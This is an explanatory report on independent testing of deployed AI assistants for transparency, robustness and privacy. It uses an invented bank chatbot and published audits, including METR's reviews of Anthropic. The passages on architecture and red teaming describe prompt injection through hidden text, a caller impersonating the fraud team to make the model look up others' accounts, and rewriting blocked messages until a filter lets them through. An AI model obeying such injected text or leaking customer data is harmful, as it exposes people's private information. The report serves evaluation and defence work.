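# Independent Testing of Deployed AI Assistants for Transparency, Robustness and Privacy

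## What a deployed assistant is and how it is tested

In independent testing, an outside organisation examines an AI assistant that people use and reports its findings to those who rely on the assistant. These assistants answer questions and carry out small tasks in ordinary language, such as explaining a bill, finding a clause in a staff handbook or rebooking a delivery. When the tester neither built nor runs the assistant, the testing is called third-party evaluation. Companies generally test to show that they comply with regulations. More of them now also see testing as a way to earn users' trust, according to the *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a voluntary guide from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA).

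Such evaluations often focus on transparency, robustness and privacy. Transparency is about whether people can find out what the assistant is, how it works and where an answer came from. Robustness is about whether it still behaves properly when the input is garbled, unusual or hostile. Privacy is about whether it keeps personal and confidential information from people who have no right to it.

Transparency, robustness and privacy are properties of a deployed assistant, meaning the whole product that people use. The AI model is only one part of that product, and mixing up the two causes a good deal of confusion about test results.

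### The parts of an assistant

The running example is an invented bank whose customer-service assistant handles a million conversations a month in English, Spanish and Polish. Customers reach it through the bank's app, its website or the phone. It searches the bank's own documents, such as fee schedules and card terms, and uses an account-lookup tool that returns balances, recent transactions and contact details. It cannot move money. The scale is realistic. NatWest Group's *Innovation and digitalisation* reports that the British bank's assistant, Cora, had 12.9 million retail conversations in 2025, half of which needed no human help. The invented bank buys its model from an outside supplier. Similarly, NatWest Group's *Being a trusted partner for tomorrow's banking through technology* describes a new financial assistant within Cora that runs on OpenAI's models.

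Suppose a customer opens the app and types, in Polish, "What did I pay in fees for taking out cash in Spain last week?" The interface passes on the text along with the customer's login. On a phone call, a separate program first turns speech into text and can get words wrong. An input filter then screens the message for abuse, attacks or sensitive details and may block it or remove part of it.

Next, software written by the bank assembles all the text the model will read. It starts with the system prompt, which contains the bank's standing instructions on tone, forbidden topics and information to withhold. It then adds passages found by the document search, in this case from the fee schedule. This technique is known as retrieval-augmented generation. If the assistant has a memory, the software also adds notes from the customer's earlier conversations. The customer's question comes last. *Developing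 trustworthy AI applications with foundation models* (Mock, Schmidt and colleagues, 2024) points out that such models take in a task and the material to work on without any explicit boundary between them. This is convenient for developers, but it also allows prompt injection, in which text typed by a user or hidden in a document makes the assistant follow an attacker's instructions.

The model, a program trained on vast amounts of text to produce likely continuations, now writes a request to the account-lookup tool. The surrounding software runs the request and adds the result to the text. The text now contains both the fee schedule and last week's withdrawals, and the model uses them to write an answer. An output filter checks the answer for harmful, misleading or sensitive content, and the app displays it.

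### A safe model in an unsafe product, and the reverse

The lookup tool shows how a product can be unsafe even when its model is safe. Suppose the bank chose a model that refused nearly every request to expose private information in its maker's tests, but the bank's programmers wrote the tool to accept any account number. A customer asking about a joint account mistypes a digit, the model passes the number to the tool, and the tool returns a stranger's balance, which appears on the customer's screen. The model did not cause the error, because nothing in the text it received showed whose account it was. Testing the model alone could not have revealed the fault, because a model on its own has no accounts to look up.

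A better tool prevents this leak even when the model is gullible. Anyone who claims to work for the bank's fraud team can get such a model to request any account, but the tool ignores the account number and takes the customer's identity from the login, so the attacker sees only their own balance. The model would still do badly in a model test. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre recommends relying on safeguards outside the model that limit what the system can do, because language models are "inherently confusable". The same model could still mislead customers about fees, which this tool does not prevent.

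Goh, Khoo and colleagues (2025) make a similar point in *Measuring What Matters*, based on testing chatbots at GovTech, the Singapore government's technology agency. They argue that an application with a poor safety score may still be fit for release, because measures such as requiring users to log in reduce the likelihood of attacks. They also stress that a perfect score does not mean zero risk.

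### How the other parts change the model's behaviour

In the two bank examples, the careful model and the gullible model each behave the same inside the product as they do alone, and only the lookup tool affects whether data leaks. In practice, the parts around a model also change how the model itself behaves, and the most striking evidence comes from document search. *RAG LLMs are Not Safer* (2025) reported that Llama-3-8B, a small model from Meta, gave unsafe answers 0.3% of the time on its own and 7.9% of the time with safe documents added. Unsafe documents made this worse, but 94.7% of the documents that the search returned contained no harmful answer.

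This odd result left open whether the cause was the documents' content, their topic or the extra length. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (Indira Saravanan and Fraser, 2026) tested these explanations by putting 346 harmful questions to five small open models under four conditions: with no documents, with a Wikipedia article that contained the answer, with articles on the same topic that did not, and with random harmless articles. Every model gave the correct answer more often when the article contained it. Llama-3.1-8B went from answering 6.4% of the harmful questions correctly to 41.3%, and Qwen-2.5-7B from 15.9% to 82.9%. The models behaved most safely with random articles, which counts against length alone as the cause. With articles on the same topic that lacked the answer, three models gave unsafe answers about as often as they had without documents, or less often, while Qwen gave them clearly more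 often. The 2025 finding about harmless documents therefore seems to hold for some models and not for others.

Giving models access to documents can change how they rank on safety. Phi-4-14B was the safest both with and without documents, but Qwen fell from third of five without documents to last once the answer was available. These are small models, and the experiment excluded commercial ones because the questions would have broken their suppliers' terms of service. The percentages should therefore not be applied to the bank, but the mechanism probably can be. An internal manual on how card fraud works might help someone commit a crime if it has been added to the search index, though a fee schedule is unlikely to.

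In *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026) tested eight families of system prompt at three levels of clarity and found that the prompts mainly changed how readily a model refused. Clearer prompts led to more refusals without reliably improving the model's ability to tell unsafe requests from safe ones. If the bank responds to a bad test result by writing stricter instructions, it may turn away more fraudsters and also more customers who ask how a scam works because they think they have fallen for one.

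Model tests are still useful. *Beyond Binary Labels* (2026) describes a test of 11 models with no filters and no system prompt, so that any refusal could be traced to the model's own training. That is the right design for comparing models, but a bank's customers can learn little from it about the bank's assistant. *Safe for Whom?* (2025) argues that most safety evaluations test isolated prompts and answers without the interface or the setting. Singapore's assurance pilot, described in AI Verify Foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, set out to narrow that gap by pairing 17 companies that run AI applications with 16 testing firms.

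### Counting failures and reading them

Quantitative testing produces counts and rates over many inputs. If testers ask the bank's assistant 600 questions about fees and 18 answers are wrong, the failure rate is 3%. Testers should report both counts with the percentage, because a 3% rate measured on 600 answers is much better evidence than one measured on 33.

In qualitative testing, experts judge material that cannot be reduced to a count. They read conversations, interview the people who run the assistant, review its documentation and probe it in open-ended ways. An expert who reads the 18 wrong answers might notice that 14 of them quote last year's fee schedule, so the bank would know what to repair. Interviews can reveal problems that conversations with the assistant would not, for instance that nobody at the bank is responsible for removing old documents from the search index. *Guideline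 for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Poretschkin, Schmitz and colleagues, 2023), a catalogue by the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS for assessing AI applications, calls for quantitative criteria where possible and accepts purely qualitative ones where numbers cannot express the objective.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test inputs with a fixed way of scoring the answers. IMDA compares it to an exam with an answer key. The grader is the person, rule or model that decides whether an answer passes, and it has to apply the rules of the product being tested. Goh and colleagues give the example of a refund chatbot whose owner wants it to decline any conversation about self-harm. A general-purpose safety classifier would pass a kind and harmless reply on the subject, even though the reply breaks the owner's rule.

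Benchmarks work well for problems that someone has already thought of. They can be repeated exactly, so testers can use them to compare two versions of an assistant. They work poorly for long conversations, where each message depends on the last answer, and for failures nobody foresaw.

Red teaming covers some of that ground. In red teaming, people or programs search for failures and adapt to what the assistant does. If it refuses, they try another story, another language or a slower approach. In cybersecurity the term usually means an attack on the whole technical system, including servers, whereas IMDA uses it for probing the content an application produces, with harmless but confusing messages as well as attacks. Red teaming differs from a benchmark because the tester adapts, however hostile the inputs may be. In its pilot, the GovTech team built 33,600 prompts by applying attack templates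 to 1,600 basic ones. Every prompt was an attack or an improper request, but the team fixed the list in advance, so the test was a benchmark.

### Testing the whole and testing the parts

Output testing judges the assistant as a whole by what it answers or does. Like customers, testers send it messages and see only what comes out, not how it works inside. To test at scale, they usually connect a program to the assistant instead of typing into the app. This can change the results if the connection bypasses parts of the assistant that customers go through.

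Component testing examines one part of the assistant, such as a filter or the document search, to find why an output went wrong. A tester can run the part by itself, or switch it off and see how the assistant behaves. The second method is slower but can reveal interactions between parts. For example, it can show that an output filter has been blocking bad outputs that a weak system prompt failed to prevent.

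Component testing is also worth doing when the outputs look fine. IMDA warns that correct answers can mask faults inside an application. For example, a customer might ask the bank's assistant about the fee for cash withdrawals abroad, and the search might return a mortgage leaflet. If the model gives the right fee anyway because it appeared in its training data, the assistant passes the output test. But if the bank later changes the fee and the search still returns the wrong leaflet, the assistant will keep quoting the old fee.

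Benchmarks and red teaming both work at either level, as these examples from the invented bank illustrate.

| | Output testing (whole assistant) | Component testing (one part) |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark | 600 fixed questions about fees, marked against the bank's own answers | The same 600 questions sent to the document search alone, counting how often it finds the right page |
| Red teaming | A tester spends an hour trying to obtain another customer's address, changing approach after each refusal | A tester rewrites a blocked message until the input filter lets it through |

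Output testing needs little more than access to the assistant. Component testing requires the bank to open its system to the tester, and the bank may also have to persuade its suppliers to do the same. How much of the testing in the right-hand column is possible therefore depends heavily on the outside tester's contract.

### Evaluation, audit, assurance and certification

Companies use several terms for this work with customers, and the terms sound interchangeable. "Evaluation" is the broadest and covers any organised attempt to establish how a system behaves or how well the people responsible control it. *Purpose of Evaluation* (US National Telecommunications and Information Administration, 2024) distinguishes checking a provider's own claims from judging a system against independent criteria. For example, a single counterexample would refute a claim by the bank that its assistant never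 shows one customer's transactions to another. Whether the assistant protects privacy well enough is harder to settle, because someone other than the bank has to define "enough".

Audit and assurance both come from accounting, where an audit verifies a company's records and assurance also examines the processes that produce them. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) applies the distinction to AI. It describes an audit as a check of a system's outcomes, mostly after release, to establish where the system breaks the rules. Assurance covers how people designed, built and introduced the system, can happen at any stage, and aims at improvement. The paper adds that other researchers use "audit" for much of what it calls assurance, so the word on a document's cover is weak evidence of which one was done.

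Assurance is useful to a customer mainly because it provides an assessor's evidence and judgement, which let others rely on a claim about a system. Certification is narrower, in that a certifying body declares that a product or an organisation meets a named standard, and the declaration is only as informative as that standard. The Lamarr Institute's *How can the trustworthiness and transparency of AI systems be guaranteed?* lists a certificate as one possible result of an evaluation, alongside a report and a quality seal.

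### Why transparency, robustness and privacy go together

Comparing a three-part evaluation with the Fraunhofer catalogue shows what the evaluation covers and what it misses. The catalogue divides trustworthiness into six dimensions, adapted from the requirements of an expert group that advised the European Commission. The German original was published in 2021, before chat assistants were common, but Mock and colleagues later applied the same six dimensions to products built on large general-purpose models.

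| Dimension | Question, after Mock and colleagues | What it could mean for the bank's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness | Does it treat everyone affected fairly? | Polish speakers get answers as good as English speakers do |
| Autonomy and control | Can people use it effectively and on their own terms? | A customer can stop and reach a member of staff |
| Transparency | Can people understand how it works and what it decides? | A customer knows that it is an AI and can see the source of a fee |
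| Reliability | Does it work reliably? | The stated fee is right, even if the question has spelling mistakes |
| Safety and security | Is it safe from attacks, accidents and errors? | Instructions hidden in a document do not take over |
| Data protection | Does it protect sensitive information? | One customer's transactions stay out of another's conversation |

In the catalogue, transparency is a separate dimension, and privacy falls under data protection, which also covers trade secrets. Robustness is one risk area within reliability and concerns corrupted or manipulated input that the system should still handle correctly. But testers of assistants commonly count prompt injection as a robustness problem too, so their use of the term also covers part of safety and security.

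Transparency, robustness and privacy are worth testing together because they interfere with one another, although the catalogue does not single them out as a set. Poretschkin and colleagues note that greater transparency can give attackers new openings. If the bank published the exact rules of its input filter, both customers and fraudsters would better understand why their messages were blocked. Auditors can use records of past conversations to reconstruct what went wrong, but those records are also a large store of personal data. A single event can also belong to two topics. If a prompt injection leads the assistant to disclose a customer's address, a weakness in robustness has caused a loss of privacy. If a separate team tested each topic, the teams could easily recommend fixes that undo each other.

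Convenience is a weaker reason for leaving dimensions out. The tests omit fairness, autonomy and control, the physical side of safety, and the large part of reliability that concerns correct answers to ordinary questions. The catalogue lets assessors skip a dimension only after an analysis shows that failure there could do little damage. They can skip fairness if the application neither processes personal data nor significantly affects people, which might be true of a system that inspects car parts but not of a bank's assistant that looks up accounts. They can never skip reliability, on the reasoning that an application whose errors did not matter could be replaced by one that gave random answers. Under these rules, the invented bank would still need an assessment of fairness and everyday accuracy after passing on transparency, robustness and privacy.

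## What makes an evaluation independent

An evaluation can be called "third-party" even when the company being tested influences much of it. Suppose the invented bank hires an outside firm, writes the 600 fee questions itself, supplies a test copy of the assistant and keeps the right to approve the report. The firm is still a third party, but the bank has influenced almost everything that a customer would want it to stay out of.

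### Five separate questions

Independence is easier to judge when it is split into separate questions:

- Who pays the evaluator? A firm that lives on the bank's fees has a reason to please the bank. Owning shares in the bank, having friends there or selling repairs for the faults it finds can have the same effect. Each of these is a conflict of interest, meaning a stake that could sway the evaluator's judgement, whether or not it does.
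- Who chooses the methods? If the bank picks the questions, it can leave out those it expects the assistant to fail, such as the ones in Polish.
- Who grants access, and can they take it back? An evaluator who depends on a login from the bank has to stop when the bank closes it.
- Who may publish? A tester who needs the bank's consent to report may do honest work that nobody ever reads.
- Who checks the evaluator? If nobody re-examines the work, customers cannot tell a careful tester from a careless one.

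An evaluation can do well on some of these and badly on others. A university team with its own grant could test the bank's assistant through an ordinary account, choose its own questions and publish whatever it found, but it could not inspect the filters or the search index. A firm under contract could inspect both, but its contract might forbid it to describe them. The company that grants deep access usually also writes the contract, so evaluators with better access often have less freedom to publish.

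*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar pattern among developers of the most advanced models. Most outside assessments of these companies rely on public information and public products. When a developer gives assessors more access, it typically uses a one-off contract whose terms are rarely public, and it can heavily influence the timing, scope and publication of the work.

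### The argument for outside testing

The usual argument for bringing in outsiders has four premises:

1. Developers gain from good results.
2. This interest biases what they test and what they report.
3. Outsiders do not have the bias.
4. Outsiders can see enough of the system to judge it.

The bank gains from a good report, which it can show to customers and to its regulator. It also gains from an accurate one, because if testing misses a fault, the bank may later have to pay compensation and lose business. This interest in accuracy is a reason to trust tests the bank runs for its own use. It is a weaker reason to trust the results the bank passes on, since a bank that finds a fault may want both to fix it and to keep it quiet.

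Having an interest in a result does not prove that anyone distorted it, but it can cause bias without anyone lying. Someone has to decide which questions to ask, which version to test and how to treat doubtful answers, and a person hoping for a pass can slightly favour that outcome each time without noticing. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates advanced AI models, found weaknesses of this general kind when it reviewed a risk report by the AI developer Anthropic. It judged that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had cited a survey about how people used its model, which METR thought provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the sample size and the framing. The review shows why a second reader is useful, but it does not show that self-interest caused the weaknesses, because an honest mistake would look the same.

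The claim that outsiders lack the bias is harder to defend. An evaluator whom the company chooses and pays can acquire much the same interest as the company, because leniency may improve its chances of being hired again. A rule that the fee must not depend on the result removes the most direct incentive to be lenient, but not the hope of repeat business. The best experimental evidence on how much that hope matters comes from research on factory pollution.

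### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, many industrial plants had to get a yearly pollution audit from a private firm. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor, who reported to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment run with the regulator to test a different arrangement. The researchers randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to new audit rules and left the other 240 under the old ones.

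The new rules changed several things at once. The researchers assigned an auditor to each plant at random, and a central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee. Independent technicians re-measured about a fifth of the readings. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were accurate.

The researchers arranged their own measurements to check both groups. Under the old rules, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in chimney emissions, but 59% actually did. The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was not. Audit firms that worked under both sets of rules reported more truthfully under the new ones, so the incentives seem to have mattered more than the honesty of individual firms. The new rules also led plants to cut their pollution by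 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants.

The bank's usual arrangement, in which it picks and pays the tester, resembles the old system in Gujarat. The numbers from Gujarat can't be applied to the bank, though, and the problem may take a different form. The audits in Gujarat were compulsory and went to a regulator who could punish the plant. If the bank commissions a test voluntarily and dislikes the result, it may be able to withhold the report, so pressure on testers could lead to missing reports more than false ones. Pollution can also be measured with an instrument and compared with a legal limit, whereas deciding whether an answer about fees is misleading depends on grading rules, which gives a tester room to be lenient without falsifying anything.

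The experiment also cannot show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid, because random assignment, re-measurement and the bonus were introduced together with that change. It does not establish that a central fund is enough by itself, or that every evaluator paid by a company skews the results in its favor.

Re-measurement is probably the easiest part to copy. Suppose a firm grades 600 answers from the bank's assistant and reports 18 failures, or 3%. A second firm, which the bank did not choose, regrades a random sample of 120 saved answers. If the first firm was right, the second should find about four failures. If it finds 15, either the first firm was lenient or the two firms understood the grading rules differently. Customers should know about either problem before they rely on the 3% figure. Regrading would not reveal that the original questions were too easy, so the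 second firm would have to write some of its own to check that.

### How much an outsider can see

The main objection to the argument's last premise is that even an unbiased evaluator can be wrong about a system it has barely seen. This is a practical problem, because the developer knows more about the system than any outside evaluator and decides what the evaluator sees. Brundage and colleagues respond with four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which indicate how much confidence an audit's findings deserve. At higher levels, auditors need more access and take less of the company's information on trust.

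| Level | Access and reliance on the company | What auditors can assess | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Limited non-public access; heavy reliance on what the company provides | Mainly the properties of a particular system | The peak of current practice, recommended as a baseline for advanced AI |
| AAL-2 | More non-public information; less reliance on the company's statements | Risks across the company as well as in its systems | Near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
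| AAL-3 | Deep access; few assumptions taken for granted | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Access deep enough to test whether the company's evidence is genuine | All of this, while ruling out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Auditors' access can include the model's internal workings, the training process, the allocation of computing power, records of management decisions and interviews with staff. How much access they need depends on the audit's scope as well as its level. To protect secrets, a company might show some material only to part of the audit team, on its own premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement.

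Brundage and colleagues designed the levels for companies that develop the most advanced AI, but the same progression makes sense for the assistant of a bank that buys its model from a supplier. With a test login and the bank's own description of the product, an evaluator can measure how the test copy behaves, but has to trust the bank that the live assistant is the same. If the evaluator can also interview staff, read the record of changes and draw its own sample of past conversations, it can check some of this itself. To rule out deliberate deception, the evaluator would also need a way to establish that nobody had swapped the system, removed records or coached the staff, and the model supplier would have to cooperate.

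Some scepticism about the proposal is fair, because several of its authors work for organisations that would gain if auditing grew, including METR and the safety-testing company UL Solutions, which assess AI systems. This is a reason to ask whether a customer of the bank needs an expensive examination of the whole company when the worry is a leaking lookup tool, but not a reason to reject the scale.

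### Testing undercover and testing by agreement

An evaluator can avoid the company's control by posing as an ordinary user, as the US Government Accountability Office does in its covert tests of public programmes. At the bank, a tester could open an account and ask the live assistant in Polish about fees. The bank could not prepare a special version, choose the questions or use a testing contract to delay publication. The tester would also use the same assistant as customers, with whatever filters are running that day.

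An undercover tester has a very limited view of the assistant. They may not know which version replied, and they cannot switch off a filter to see how the assistant would respond without it. Privacy tests are especially awkward because a tester who tries to extract another customer's address from the live assistant may succeed, exposing a real person. The bank could, by agreement with the tester, set up fictitious customers for these tests.

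OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) gives an unusually detailed account of testing by agreement with the developer. The company has given outside testers early versions of models, versions with fewer safeguards and, in some cases, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. By trying models with and without safeguards, which ordinary users cannot do, testers working on cybersecurity and biological risks could distinguish what a model can do from what its safeguards prevent.

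In exchange, testers sign confidentiality agreements. In the contract excerpts that OpenAI published, its confidential information includes the tester's own work product and the terms of the agreement. Testers may use their work for non-commercial research, but they need OpenAI's written approval before publishing. Another, looser excerpt exempts non-commercial research publications to the extent that their results come from versions already available to the public, and it ends the duty of confidentiality after two years, except for trade secrets.

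OpenAI says that it reviews publications for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several testers, including METR and Apollo Research, have published reports after such a review. Companies should get a chance to correct errors, as Brundage and colleagues recommend, provided they can't use it to influence the conclusions. A right to approve publication goes further than a right to comment, and it can affect what testers report even if OpenAI never refuses anything. A tester who wants approval, or another contract, might soften a finding before submitting it, without readers knowing.

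The payment terms do more to protect independence. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, as money or as credit for using its models, though some decline it. The company says that payment never depends on the results. But the experience in Gujarat suggests that even when the fee is fixed, the results can still affect who gets the next job.

Undercover testers avoid these contracts but may break a company's terms of service, which often forbid the attacks and harmful requests that make up a robustness test. A tester who sends them could lose the account or face a legal claim. The experiment with 346 harmful questions described earlier left out commercial models for this reason.

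Brundage and colleagues propose targeted safe harbours, which are legal or contractual protections for people who test in good faith. The protection would apply only if auditors followed established good practice, and someone should still be liable for any harm. If the bank agreed not to sue a tester, that agreement would not bind its model supplier or a customer whose details the tester had exposed.

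The bank can combine the two approaches. It could give an outside firm deep access under a contract that also lets the firm put a smaller set of the same questions to the live assistant, from accounts the bank cannot identify. If the test copy gets 3% of the answers wrong and the live assistant gets far more wrong, the firm has learned something about the live product that it could not have learned from documentation.

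### Two hard cases

NORC, a US research organisation, and METR both published evaluations in 2026 that are difficult to place. The five questions help to show why.

| | NORC's *THIA Red-Teaming Summary* (2026) | METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Who paid? | NORC employed the testers | METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models |
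| Who chose the methods? | NORC | METR, drawing partly on Anthropic's data and its own performance index |
| Who granted access? | NORC | Anthropic |
| Who could publish? | NORC | METR, subject to Anthropic's redactions |
| Who checked the work? | NORC names no outside checker | Outsiders can check only what Anthropic left in |

NORC uses THIA, an assistant for people who care for older adults, only in research studies. To test it, five NORC staff members gave it 28 prompts covering safety, reliability and suitability for different groups. The testers included health researchers, technical staff, and non-technical staff who acted as ordinary users. NORC called the evaluations "independent and objective" because none of the five belonged to the THIA project team.

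Keeping the project team out of the testing helps, because people who built a product tend to use it the way they meant it to be used, and a colleague from another department has less to defend. The exercise also found real faults. For example, THIA repeated a user's name after the user disclosed a crisis, and NORC responded by adding a filter for personal information. But the testers and the builders share an employer, which also decided what to publish, so "internal testing by uninvolved colleagues" would be a clearer description. This matters most for favourable findings, such as "Zero Hallucinations" from 28 prompts, because it is easier to believe an organisation when it admits a fault in its own product than when it reports a success.

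METR assessed the speed of research at Anthropic, not a deployed assistant, but the case is revealing because METR had extensive access while readers received very little. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time staff inside the company for eleven weeks and conducted about fifteen interviews. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks at around twice the earlier rate, but would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times.

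Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR was free to disclose this, and had also secured the right to say whether its findings depended significantly on redacted material. It published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers can see where evidence is missing but cannot recover it. When a committee of British MPs asked about the redactions, White (2026), Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, replied on December 4 that the company could not supply the full report or the missing information. White accepted that this makes METR's work hard for others to verify, and described it as a trade-off.

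White also wrote that Anthropic broadly agrees with METR's conclusions. This is weak reassurance because it is not obvious which conclusions the company would have preferred. A finding of rapid progress may alarm a regulator but please an investor, whereas every plant in Gujarat wanted a low reading.

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, had argued two months earlier that METR was too close to the company, had too few staff, and had no authority except what Anthropic could revoke. The newsletter quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit.

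METR's record counts against the strongest version of this criticism. Besides faulting the February risk report, METR disagreed with Anthropic on an important point in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR accepted that catastrophic risks from the models in question were low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An evaluator that was merely doing the company a favour would be unlikely to publish that. But willingness to criticise does not answer the point about authority, since a company can end voluntary access whenever the criticism becomes too damaging.

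In October 2026 Anthropic announced terms for a longer arrangement. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) promises METR employee-level access and says that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they assess or depend on it financially or operationally. A Ukrainian news report, *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), says that six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and internal tools. It also says that Anthropic cannot veto publication but can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

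Those limits on redaction are tighter than in the November assessment, which allowed any non-public information to be removed. The laptops and offices let METR see what a customer or visiting auditor would miss, but they also make its daily work depend on the company it is evaluating.

### Accrediting the testers

A customer who reads an evaluation of the bank's assistant usually has no way to judge the firm that did it. Two accreditation schemes began to address this in the second half of 2026.

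Singapore's accreditation scheme comes from the AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of the government agency IMDA. Chee (2026), in *Singapore launches new toolkit to help firms test AI agents*, names the first five accredited firms, announced on October 14: AIDX Tech, Knovel Engineering, PwC Singapore, Resaro and Vulcan. Assessors look at a firm's technical competence, track record, capacity to deliver and finances. AsiaOne's *'No single safeguard is sufficient'* (2026) adds that accreditation lasts one year and covers specific testing skills, so an accredited firm may not be qualified to test every type of AI system.

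The other scheme belongs to CREST, an international non-profit that accredits cybersecurity companies. Tarre (2026), in *CREST launches AI testing standard for cyber firms*, reported its launch in August. Firms must already hold CREST's accreditation for penetration testing (trying to break into a computer system with the owner's permission) or apply for both accreditations together. The standard covers the whole product, including system instructions, document search, memory and tools, so it fits a deployed assistant better than a standard for testing models alone would. By November 11 CREST had accredited its first four firms. Salivio (2026), in *Capture The Bug wins CREST AI security testing accolade*, lists them as Capture The Bug, founded in New Zealand; Cyberis Reply and CyberLab, from the United Kingdom; and Swarmnetics, from Singapore.

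Buyers could easily confuse this with another CREST accreditation, which Simpson (2026) announced on the organisation's website in July. That one covers how a security firm uses AI in its own work. A firm could be very good at using AI to find vulnerabilities in websites but know little about testing a bank's assistant for prompt injection.

Both new schemes mainly assess competence. CREST accreditation is relevant to robustness against attack and to data leaks, but has little bearing on whether customers can tell where an answer came from. Singapore's criteria, set out in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme*, cover technical skill, good standing, finances, operations and scope of business, but include no test of whether a firm depends too heavily on a client. The foundation warns that accreditation does not guarantee that a tested system is safe, and that an assessment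 does not cover later changes to the system.

The accrediting bodies have interests of their own. Singapore's scheme charges no application or accreditation fees, which removes one reason to admit weak firms, but it also aims to help build a local testing industry. CREST developed its standard with the sector, in response to demand from its members, who know the work well but have a commercial interest in how strict the standard is.

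Brundage and colleagues suggest a stronger check on auditors of the most advanced AI companies, a non-profit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that oversees the auditors of US public companies. The government would approve its standards, and it could revoke a firm's accreditation. They would also require auditors to disclose their financial relationships, impose waiting periods on people who move between AI companies and audit firms, and standardise contracts so that a company cannot shop around for a lenient auditor. Without such rules, a customer of the bank has to look for the same facts in the evaluation report, starting with who paid for it and who had the right to change it.

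## Combining scored tests with expert judgement

An evaluator with good access and the freedom to publish still has to decide what evidence to collect. A thorough evaluation of an assistant uses both scored tests and expert judgement, because each can establish things the other cannot.

### What one failure proves and what a rate adds

Suppose a tester gets the invented bank's assistant to reveal another customer's address. The saved conversation proves that this can happen but gives almost no idea of how often. The tester may have needed two days and a very odd series of messages, or may have succeeded on the first try.

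A scored test measures how often an assistant fails. If testers send 500 requests for other people's addresses and 5 succeed, the failure rate is 1% for those requests, in the languages tested, on that version of the assistant. Other requests could give a very different rate. If none of the 500 succeed, testers can calculate a confidence interval, a range of true rates that fit the data, to show how common leaks could still be.

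A failure rate also gives every failure the same weight, so telling a customer the wrong opening hours counts as much as telling them the wrong way to report a stolen card. Experts have to judge which failures matter and often work out what caused them.

### From interviews to causes

A combined evaluation of the bank's phone assistant might start with interviews and documents. The evaluator talks to the people who built the assistant, the staff who take over when it fails and a few customers, and reads complaints and change records. An engineer mentions that the bank bought its speech-to-text program for English and Spanish and added Polish a year later, and nobody remembers testing it with Polish callers.

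The evaluator then lists the risks and decides which ones to test. AI Verify Foundation's *Assurance Pilot Main Report* (2025), on the Singapore pilot introduced earlier, describes two ways to do this. Some participants ranked the risks in a comprehensive catalogue. Others began with what mattered most to the company and the people affected, which is often faster but can leave decisions to justify later. The companies set their own priorities, naming inaccuracy, which included poor robustness, for 15 applications, inappropriate disclosure of data for three, and inadequate transparency towards users for one. An outside evaluator who leaves this choice to the company may never test what the company's customers worry about.

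Exploratory probing comes next. A tester phones the bank's assistant, asks in Polish what it costs to withdraw cash abroad, and is told the fee for domestic withdrawals. In 40 more calls with different accents and background noise, the tester hears the same mistake twice more. Three mistakes in 41 calls is not a useful failure rate, because the tester kept changing the calls to provoke the mistake.

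To measure the fault, the evaluator writes 300 new questions about fees, has Polish speakers record them, and sends the assistant both the recordings and the typed text. The evaluator leaves out the calls that revealed the fault, because including known failures would inflate the error rate. The assistant gets 27 of the spoken questions wrong (9%) and 9 of the typed ones (3%). The evaluator chose questions in which one misheard word changes the fee, so neither figure is an error rate for Polish customers in general.

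A Polish-speaking specialist in the bank's fees now reads the 27 wrong answers alongside the transcripts and finds that 18 transcripts are missing the word for "abroad". To confirm the cause with a component test, the evaluator corrects the transcripts by hand and runs them through the model again, and wrong answers fall from 27 to 10. Without this test, the bank might have rewritten the model's instructions and fixed almost nothing. Once the bank has repaired the speech program, the evaluator should test again with new questions, because the bank has seen the old ones.

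### Writing the grading rules

Every failure rate depends on a decision about which answers fail. For the phone test, the rule might be that an answer fails if a customer who relied on it would expect the wrong fee. This leaves awkward cases, such as when the assistant refuses to answer or gives the right fee along with a wrong one for another card. The evaluator should settle such cases in writing before grading starts.

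The technical name of a measure can leave unclear what it checks. AI Verify Foundation points out that a standard score for "faithfulness" may check whether the source documents support an answer or only whether they contradict it. If a bank's assistant promises students a discount that the fee schedule never mentions, the answer fails the check for support but passes the check for contradiction.

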